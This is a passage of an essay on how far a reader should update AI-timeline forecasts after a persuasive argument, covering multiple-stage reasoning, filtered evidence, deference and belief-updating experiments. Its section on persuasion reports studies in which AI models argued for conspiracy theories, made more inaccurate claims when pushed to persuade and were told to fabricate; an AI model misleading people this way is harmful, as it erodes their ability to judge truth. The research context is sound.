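The same limit applies to timelines. If the essay implied 99.9% instead of 80%, and the reader still gave the argument a 40% chance of being sound, they would go to 52% instead of 44%. A supposed proof that transformative AI is impossible within five years would lower their estimate from 20% to 1% only if they were 95% sure it was sound. The reader has little reason to update further when an essayist claims more certainty without making the argument more reliable.

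Even people who agree with a very confident argument can accept this. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares the pessimism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. But he thinks a non-expert who becomes as pessimistic as its authors after reading it is probably making a mistake.

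### When splitting a claim into steps misleads

Listing the steps of an argument helps guard against accepting it too readily, but it can also make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to get through six stages, with about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

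Yudkowsky describes several mistakes that lead to results like this. When people estimate the probability of each stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, or they remember but don't change their picture of the world enough to match. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding a few more stages at 60% or 80% can bring any total close to zero.

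Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges that Silver's 2% could still have been reasonable. Giving each of the first four stages a 40% chance and the last two together 74% also comes to about 2%. It objects to his estimates for the later stages, because a candidate who has survived the early ones is probably stronger than expected, and is then likely to survive the rest.

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, so that someone frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had decided in advance what result would persuade him to sign up. He concedes that it is hard to imagine fully how different the world would be after a series of surprises. But he points out that businesses routinely predict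 how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step in between, and that this works better than guessing the total. Businesses can measure those steps repeatedly, however, while forecasters can't do the same for the steps to transformative AI.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the method to timelines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their threshold is high, because AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and people must have deployed it at scale. They list ten requirements and give each a probability. These include the right algorithms (60%), running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and no derailment by war (70%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

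In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%, so slightly more caution at each step greatly lowers the result. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and used conditional probabilities. In the discussion of the paper, a reader objected that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production are strongly correlated. The reply was that the paper allows for this, and that its 46% forecast for chip production would have been far lower if it had not been conditional on the earlier steps.

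The derailments are harder to defend. If the world has already built the chips, power plants and robots by 2043, a war or a depression probably hasn't stopped it from building them. Yet the five derailments together reduce the estimate by more than 60%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some steps might make more sense in a different order, but they think this matters more for their 2100 estimates.

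The soundness formula also applies to their whole estimate. The judges of the contest they entered had credences of about 10% to 45%. A judge who started at 25% and thought the paper had an 80% chance of being sound would end at 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 5%, nearly all of it from the chance that the paper is unsound.

The steps in the reader's essay work differently from these ten requirements. If cheap robots really are a requirement, transformative AI can't arrive without them. But if one step of the essay fails, the reader only has to discard the essay and go back to the fallback. Splitting the essay into eight steps at 80% each instead of four would lower its chance of being sound from 41% to 17%, but the reader's estimate would still be 30%. Extra steps could not take that estimate below 20% unless they also lowered the fallback.

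The reverse mistake is to list many ways something could happen and add up their probabilities. Suppose somebody names five routes to transformative AI within five years and gives each a 15% chance. The sum is 75%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 56%. If they all depend on investment continuing to grow, that chance could be close to 15%. Few people do the sum explicitly, but they say there are many paths to the same outcome, and the listener imagines a large total.

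Either mistake can support either side of a debate. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character argues that safety measures will fail because two dozen things will change once AI is more powerful than humans. The other points out that if each of 24 problems independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all go well is only about 29%. Someone could have argued in the same way that AI would never draw attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. But those problems weren't independent, and better training solved many of them together.

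Harms found the same difficulty in a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of an AI catastrophe. The blogger said he had made each stage conditional on the others. Harms thought the blogger still hadn't imagined the worlds those conditions describe in enough detail, and had left out other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human power. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead lists four ways humanity could survive, including a scientific barrier to very powerful AI and a ban on research. This approach has the opposite weakness, since overlooking a way to survive makes catastrophe look too likely. Calculating the risk both ways is a useful test, because a large gap between the answers suggests that at least one of the lists is misleading.

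### Arguments that few people have tried to refute

The reader couldn't find a mistake in the essay, but somebody better qualified might. Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, urged this kind of caution about the case for working on risks from AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted that case, later interviewed him about it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, people had given millions of dollars and changed careers because of these arguments, and Garfinkel thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny given their influence. He still wanted the field to grow.

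Some people who believed the arguments agreed with Garfinkel. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* says, "We have no good critics." Prominent machine learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were too obviously wrong to be worth a detailed reply. A commenter on that post mentioned, as a partial exception, that Kaufman had discussed the arguments with many AI professionals. A member of an AI safety reading group recorded 80 minutes of video in response to Garfinkel's interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* strongly recommends the interview but objects that a podcast is a poor format for examining texts critically.

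An argument is also hard to refute when it exists in many versions, because its defenders can always say that the critic chose the wrong one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that there was "no standard argument to respond to" until *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came close to providing one.

A lack of published objections is weak evidence that an essay is sound unless capable people have tried to find some. Suppose the reader gives the essay a 40% chance of being sound, and a hostile expert would find the flaw in two out of three unsound essays and never claim to find one in a sound essay. If the expert examines the essay and finds nothing, its chance of being sound rises to 67% and the reader's credence rises from 44% to 60%. If no such expert has looked, the reader should stay at 44%, however long the essay has gone unanswered.

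## How the argument reached the reader, and who had already weighed it

Readers usually find an essay on AI timelines because a friend recommended it or because hundreds of likes put it near the top of a website. People recommend and like convincing essays more often, so the essays a reader comes across will tend to be convincing whether or not their conclusions are true.

Suppose nine people write essays arguing that transformative AI will arrive within five years, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that it will. Each essay has a 25% chance of convincing the reader if the conclusion is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the reader opens one at random and finds it convincing, the likelihood ratio is 2.5 and their credence should rise to 38%. But suppose instead that the reader's friends read all nine and pass on any that would convince the reader. The chance that at least one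 convincing essay reaches the reader is then about 90% if the conclusion is true and 60% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.5, so the reader's credence should rise to 27%, even if they receive the same essay they would have opened at random.

In the soundness formula, 27% corresponds to an essay with about a 12% chance of being sound. A reader who puts that chance at 40% needs some reason other than having enjoyed the essay, such as having checked its hardest step, to think it is better than most of the convincing ones that reach them.

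### The clever arguer

Evidence is filtered when somebody selects it because it supports a particular conclusion. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes down that the diamond is in box B and then lists only the signs that point that way, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes and then works out a probability from them. The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so it mainly shows which owner paid him more.

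How far to update on a selective report depends on how the speaker chose what to include. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything. It is 89% if the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips. It is 59% if the speaker wanted the coin to look biased towards heads and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three. If the speaker reported every head, it is 6%, because the other seven flips must have been tails.

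dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that it is usually hard to make a convincing case for something false, so even a hired arguer's success tells the listener something. His failure does too. In the discussion of the coin post, a commenter points out that if the arguer's case is exactly as good as one would expect when the signs are evenly balanced, the listener should stay at 50%. If it is worse, they should go lower. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar point with a statistical model. Yudkowsky adds that the listener's credence should rise while the arguer keeps producing new points and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener then knows he has no more.

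This can help with arguments from people who have an obvious interest in the conclusion. For example, a company looking for investors might publish its case for rapid AI progress. Before reading it, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the case will be thin if transformative AI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. A thin case should then lower their credence that transformative AI is near from 20% to about 6%, even if every point in it favours rapid progress.

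Yudkowsky also warns people not to dismiss every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who regularly argues about a subject probably already knows the best points on their own side, so they can't assume that evidence they haven't seen would offset an awkward new fact. A newcomer who has heard only one side should be much more cautious. The easiest remedy is to find the strongest essay for the opposite conclusion before updating. Courts do something similar when they hear from two biased lawyers, but they usually have only two verdicts to choose from. AI forecasts have more possible answers, so an essay predicting transformative AI in five years and another predicting it in 30 might both leave out the possibility that progress stalls and then jumps.

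### When to ignore a convincing argument

When Scott Alexander was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox account of ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he says that reading other cranks finally freed him. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so some of the theories he found convincing had to be false. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say about the period and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives him no reason to update.

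Alexander thinks most people should behave like this nearly all the time, because otherwise any smooth talker could talk them into anything. But he also gives the best reply to this advice. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but only they can discover that everyone is wrong about something. The rest of us won't consider that possibility until somebody makes the discovery.

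Whether a reader should ignore arguments about AI timelines depends on how well they can tell good ones from bad ones. They can test themselves as Alexander did, by reading the best case for five years and the best case for 30. If each seems almost proved while they are reading it, their conviction is very weak evidence and they should stay near 20%. Demski had some reason to worry about this, since his views followed whoever he had talked to last. A reader who can say which step of an essay fails, and can get a knowledgeable opponent to agree, is in a better position to judge the arguments. Readers may also judge some steps better than others. An electrical engineer could be a good judge of whether the power for new data centres will be available but a poor judge of whether AI can automate research.

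Alexander could fall back on a consensus among archaeologists, but experts on AI disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, so a reader who ignores the essay has only a broad range of opinion to return to. Even if the reader stays at 20%, that chance of an event this large is enough to justify a lot of preparation. Researchers, forecasters and government advisers can't all wait for a consensus, because it might not form until transformative AI is almost here. They can show an argument to critics and act on it in ways they can later reverse. A student who can't assess an essay and would have to abandon a degree to act on it has much better reason to ignore it.

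### Does persuasion favour the truth?

The 90% and 60% above were guesses. Several recent experiments measure something similar, using AI systems as persuaders because experimenters can tell the same system to argue for either side.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants and a model without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the AI was usually right when it argued against them, but on average this gave it no clear advantage.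 Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly stronger.

The truth did have an advantage when people changed their minds by a lot. The AI moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. If we treat the theories as false, a change that large favours the AI's side by a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That would move the reader from 20% to 36%, far short of the essay's 80%.

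Honesty made a bigger difference. When Costello and colleagues told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the conspiracies raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11 points. So a convincing essay is better evidence if its author is known for checking facts and admitting those that weaken their case.

Two larger projects studied political opinions in Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 AI models about one or more of 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most effective instruction, to provide plenty of facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the models less accurate. For one version of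 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that lies persuade better than facts. When they told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims gave no extra benefit after accounting for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people through the quantity of information they provided, and to have made more mistakes as they provided more.

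*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but the AI lost its advantage over them when it had to write short messages at human speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

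Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Political opinions are only partly like forecasts. People can disagree about a tax because they want different things, and no later event will show which of them was right. Participants also rated their agreement with a policy rather than the probability of an event. And they were chatting with a persuader who could answer their objections, which in the 2025 experiments worked 41% to 52% better than having them read a 200-word message. These effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how far an essay will move a reader's timeline. People's trouble spotting false claims is more likely to carry over, because essays about AI are also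 full of factual claims that few readers check. An essay with 40 statistics can feel much stronger than one with four, even if its conclusion depends on only two of the 40.

Quiz questions are closer to forecasts because they have right answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid humans at talking people into both right and wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five puzzles about science, logic or probability with an AI adviser that was either always right or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. People who got no such feedback followed the always-right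 adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Readers of long-range AI forecasts mostly get no feedback either, since nobody can tell them this year whether an essay about 2031 was right.

### Arguments that forecasters have already heard

An argument that is new to the reader may already be familiar to everyone who studies the subject. Someone who reads a month-old report about a company's profits learns something, but shouldn't expect the share price to jump, because investors read it weeks ago.

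The same applies to a reader who took their 20% from an aggregate forecast, which combines the estimates of many people. If the forecasters made their estimates after the essay came out, and most of them knew about it, the 20% already reflects their judgment of the essay, so moving to 27% would count it twice. If the reader is 80% sure that the forecasters took proper account of the essay, their new estimate should be about 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 27%, or 21%.

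Relying on an existing forecast works only if the forecasters had already considered the argument. A survey published in autumn may contain answers given in spring, and some participants on forecasting websites don't return to update their numbers. The forecast might also be about a different event, such as AI passing a set of tests, in which case the argument could still change what the reader believes about the step from passing those tests to transformative AI. The reader has more reason to update if the argument is very recent or relies on specialist knowledge that few forecasters have.

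Forecasters may have understood the argument even if their estimates moved less than the reader expected. They may have read it along with five replies that the reader hasn't seen. Forecasters have also often changed their estimates surprisingly little even after months of organised debate, so one more essay might not have moved their estimates much.

### Several voices, one source

Suppose a podcast host, a newspaper columnist and a colleague all tell the reader that transformative AI is probably less than five years away. If their statements were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 3.4 and would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 46%. But if the host interviewed the essayist, the columnist listened to the podcast, and the colleague read the column, the reader has heard one argument three times and should move only to about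 27%.

The repetition has a little value, because any of the three could have noticed a mistake. But people who notice a mistake are less likely to recommend the essay, so the reader mostly hears from those who didn't. Famous forecasts are repeated on a larger scale. Many news outlets covered *AI 2027*, and someone who read five articles about it had still seen only one forecast.

Experts can pass on one another's opinions in the same way. If ten of them put the chance at 40%, but eight took their figure mainly from the other two, the reader has little more than two independent opinions. The reader can ask people what they based their estimate on and what they would have believed without hearing anyone else's. If the answers mostly trace back to the same essay or chart, the reader should update on it only once.

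### Deferring and judging for oneself

Hahn argues that an appeal to authority is strong only if the authority is more likely to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Relevant expertise usually makes this so, but fame or power may not. A chip designer's view on how fast computing costs will fall should therefore count for more than a celebrity's, though the designer's view on how quickly hospitals will adopt AI may not count for much.

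The case for deferring to a good aggregate is that its members have together considered far more arguments than the reader could, and some of their individual errors cancel out. A reader whose forecast is far from the aggregate has to believe they see something that many equally informed people have missed. Few people have a forecasting record that would justify that belief.

An aggregate forecast is only useful if enough of the forecasters think for themselves. If everybody defers, it just reflects what the first few people believed. Experts are also self-selected. People who find the case for early transformative AI convincing are more likely to make a career of studying it than people who find it silly, so the field's average forecast could be too early even if every expert is careful and honest. Where experts disagree by decades, the reader has to use some judgement even to decide whom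 to trust.

A reader can get most of the benefits of both by keeping two numbers. The reader who gave the essay a 40% chance of being sound reached 44% on their own. If the aggregate forecast is 20% and they give it three times the weight of their own estimate, they should plan around 26%. But if a survey asks for their independent view, they should answer 44%, because answering 26% would count the other forecasters' opinions a second time.

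## How people misjudge the strength of arguments and stories

The 40% chance of soundness and both numbers the reader now keeps depend on the reader's judgment of how strong the essay is. Psychologists and economists have tested this kind of judgment for decades, mostly with coins, cards and coloured balls, because these let them calculate the right answer. People sometimes update too much and sometimes too little, and the experiments give a fairly good idea of when to expect each mistake.

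### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

By the early 1990s, psychologists had established two seemingly contradictory findings: people changed their minds too slowly in some experiments and drew bold conclusions from tiny samples in others. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky reconciled the two by distinguishing the strength of evidence, or how extreme it is, from its weight, or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, the strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the weight depends on how well the writer knows them.

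In one of their experiments, participants imagined spinning a coin that favoured one side by 3 to 2, without knowing which side. They saw different sets of results and said how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. Only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, so five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins are equally good evidence, and both justify 88% confidence. The median answer was 92.5% for the first and 60% for the second. Participants paid attention to the proportion of heads and largely neglected the number of spins. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) extended the idea to laboratory markets, where strength and weight also affected trading and prices.

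Suppose one essay derives an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years from one elegant mechanism, while a survey of 40 dull indicators leans slightly towards a later date. The essay is like the five heads in a row, and the survey is like the 19 out of 33. Readers will probably give the essay too much influence and the survey too little. This mistake may be even easier to make than the one with coins, because an essay has no stated sample size.

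### Signs that a trend has broken

Many arguments about timelines claim that a trend has changed, for instance that making models bigger no longer improves them or that progress has begun to accelerate. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied how people respond to signs of such a change. They mention two companies that misjudged the signs. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in an X-ray manufacturing method and committed significant resources to it, but the industry never switched to it. Schwinn, the leading American bicycle company, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its position.

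In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from a bin of mostly red balls. Before each draw, it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue balls. Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch from 2% to 20% per draw and the mix of colours from 60:40 to 90:10, and they showed participants both numbers on the screen throughout. Forty participants each watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after every ball, estimated the probability that the computer had switched bins.

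A blue ball suggests a switch, but how strongly depends on how common switches are and how different the bins are. If the first ball is blue, the chance of a switch is only 3% when switches are rare and the bins are similar (2% and 60:40), but 69% when switches are common and the bins are very different (20% and 90:10). Participants adjusted for these differences much less than they should have. When switches were most common and the bins most different, a typical blue ball should have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. When switches were rarest and the bins most similar, it should have raised their estimate by 6 points, but it raised it by 2.

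Participants therefore underreacted in both settings, and in 11 of the 12 that Massey and Wu tried. Massey and Wu's hypothesis, which they call system neglect, is only about how reactions differ between settings. It predicts relatively more overreaction when change is rare and the signs are noisy, and relatively more underreaction when change is common and the signs are precise.

The difference was larger when 50 other participants had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they first did so when the chance of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most changeable and precise one. The pattern remained in a further experiment using sequences for which the right answer was about the same in every setting, so random error alone can't explain it.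 Practice helped a little, but only over the first few sequences. More recently, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reported the same neglect in participants who could see the relevant probabilities on a screen.

To apply this to AI, a reader has to decide which setting a claim belongs to. Suppose a trend breaks about once in 20 years, and a disappointing new model is twice as likely in a year when it breaks as in a year when it doesn't. One disappointing model should then raise the chance of a break that year from 5% to about 10%. This is a stable and noisy setting, so people are likely to announce the end of the trend too soon. Training methods change more often, with companies making a big change about every two years by Demski's count. A clear demonstration that a new method works should therefore prompt a large update, and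 people may well update too little.

Griffin and Tversky's result predicts that one dramatic failure will do more than two years of slight shortfalls to persuade people that a trend has broken, even if the shortfalls are better evidence. An essayist who announces a break will usually describe the latest sign in detail, but the reader also needs to know how often such trends break and how often the same sign has appeared without a break.

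### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

Most experiments with balls or cards had found underreaction, but nearly all had used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, also tested much weaker evidence. They told 500 participants about two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward numbers that made the size of the update hard to work out, though its direction was obvious. Varying the number of diamonds and spades gave 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20.

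They define the true strength of a piece of evidence, S, as the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. This formula fitted the participants' average answers well:

perceived strength = k × S^β, with k = 0.88 and β = 0.76

If people judged strength correctly, k and β would both be 1. Because β is less than 1, perceived strength rises more slowly than true strength. Perceived and true strength are equal when the card has a 64% chance of coming from the deck it favours, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Participants overreacted to evidence weaker than this, and treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they really were. They underreacted to stronger evidence, and treated the strongest cards as about two-thirds as strong as they really were.

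If the formula also held for a reader who starts at 20%, it would give these results:

| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new credence | Credence the reader would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 27% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 50% | 44% |
| 16 | 6.8 | 80% | 63% |

In the main experiment, both decks were equally likely at the start, but the same pattern appeared in a follow-up with 500 people that used starting probabilities as low as 25%.

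Augenblick and colleagues explain this pattern by supposing that people know which way to update but only roughly how far. Because people realise this, they lean towards a moderate update, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. In line with this explanation, the pattern was stronger among participants who were less experienced with the task, less consistent or less sure of their answers.

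The table's small errors for weak evidence accumulate. Somebody who follows AI news might see 20 independent items that favour early transformative AI, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Their credence should go from 20% to 63%, but the formula would take it to 83%. If the items pointed in both directions, their credence would fluctuate more than it should.

The same figures make this bias a less likely explanation for a jump from 20% to 80% after one essay. If the essay deserves a ratio of 1.5 and the reader treats it as twice as strong, which means squaring the ratio, they would only reach 36%. A reader who reaches 80% has probably misjudged the essay in some other way. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people's estimates of strength are rough but reasonable, and they accept that their prediction can fail when the estimates are systematically biased. Such bias is more likely with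 an essay written to persuade than with a card.

### Basketball, betting and share prices

To test whether people make the same mistake outside card games, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate each team's chance of winning at various moments in a game. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can decide a close game. Compared with estimates based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter baskets about 1.6 times as much weight and fourth-quarter baskets less than two-thirds as much. They switched from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

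For real bets, nobody knows how far each piece of news should have moved the odds, so Augenblick and colleagues compared the total movement in a probability with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.16 at 80%. If people update correctly, movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal on average. A probability that rises three percentage points and then falls back has moved by 0.0018 with no fall in uncertainty. When this happens often, people are reacting to news that contains very little information.

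The data came from more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 games in five sports. In every sport, the odds moved too much early in the game and too little after a certain point.

They found a similar pattern in about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These prices imply probabilities for where the index will be on a fixed date. Until a few weeks before that date, uncertainty barely fell from day to day, yet the implied probabilities kept rising and falling. In the last two weeks, the probabilities moved by the right amount or too little.

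The case for expecting overreaction about timelines rests mainly on this result. Transformative AI may be years or decades away, so most of this week's news should hardly change anyone's forecast of when it will arrive. But the evidence is indirect. Market prices are not any one person's beliefs, and other mistakes, such as neglecting base rates, can also cause too much movement. The options concerned only the next few months, so extending the pattern to 20 years is a guess, though a reasonable one.

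People can also overreact to strong evidence. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, point out that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features. In their model, people start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to it. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card experiment. If they neglect more than one, they can become too sensitive to another feature and overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The paper's experiments support the model.

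An essay has many such features, including the quality of its reasoning, the number of steps, the author's record and how it reached the reader. A reader who concentrates on the reasoning and mostly neglects the rest could easily overreact to both good and bad essays. The card experiment is therefore a poor reason to update a little more on a strong essay.

### Why a story seems more likely than its ending

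Extra details in a story can also make an event seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America in the coming year that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though every such earthquake would also produce a flood in North America. Tversky and Kahneman call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

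Expertise did little to prevent this error. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of professionals estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high.

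"An AI company automates its own research in 2029, its rivals rush to catch up, and transformative AI arrives by 2031" has to be less likely than "transformative AI arrives by 2031", but it may feel more likely because it gives a reason. A long scenario such as *AI 2027* contains far more details, and the chance that all of them come true is tiny however plausible each one seems.

We cannot tell from this which estimate was wrong. The students who considered only the flood may have forgotten about earthquakes, in which case their number was too low. The fallacy becomes less common when people think about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants about the people in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and about those who were over 55 and had had one. About two-thirds of participants made the error when asked for percentages, but only a quarter did when asked how many of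 100 people fitted each description. A reader could imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which transformative AI arrives by 2031, then those in which it arrives by then in the way the story describes.

Simply imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in 1978 that each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, even though neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

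Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments on explanation and imagination in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people become more confident in a possibility when a task makes them temporarily treat it as true, as explaining how it could happen does. They start to see the problem from that point of view, interpret evidence to fit it and find it harder to switch to an alternative. Reading a scenario is such a task, because readers have to temporarily accept its events for 2028 to follow those for 2029.

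Looking for reasons against a conclusion helps people judge how confident to be in it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer questions, list reasons and say how likely their answers were to be right. Listing a reason against their answer made their confidence more realistic, but listing a reason in favour did not, apparently because they had already thought of the supporting reasons. After finishing a scenario, a reader will therefore probably learn more from spending ten minutes imagining that transformative AI had not arrived by 2031, and explaining why, than from rereading the scenario.

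### Probabilities that add up to too much

Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, describes how such errors arise. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

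where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. When someone breaks A down into specific possibilities, its total support usually grows, because people remember possibilities they had overlooked and give more weight to those that the description mentions. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked about the cause of a randomly chosen death. People put the chance of "natural causes" at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers came to 73%.

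Suppose "transformative AI within five years" has a support of 1 for the reader and "later or never" has a support of 4. The reader's credence in early arrival is then 1 / 5, or 20%. A scenario writer describes three routes to early arrival, each with a support of 0.8. Early arrival now has a total support of 2.4, so the reader's credence rises to 2.4 / 6.4, or 38%. If somebody also describes three ways it could take longer, each with a support of 2.5, the credence falls to 2.4 / 9.9, or 24%. The first set of descriptions raised the reader's credence by 18 points mainly because the reader had heard details about only one side.

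In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would secede. As they worked through detailed scenarios leading to different outcomes, each outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

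The effect was greatest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and easily imagine how things could turn out differently. In most of his other tests, foxes were better forecasters than hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea. But foxes found it easy to believe in many scenarios, so they gave too much probability to too many of them. Open-minded readers of AI scenarios could make the same mistake.

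Forecasters can make their probabilities add up to 100% by dividing each one by the sum. For example, if three outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, estimates of 60%, 50% and 40% become 40%, 33% and 27%. The corrected numbers can still be wrong, because dividing by the sum keeps an outcome with a brilliant scenario behind it ahead of one that nobody has written about.

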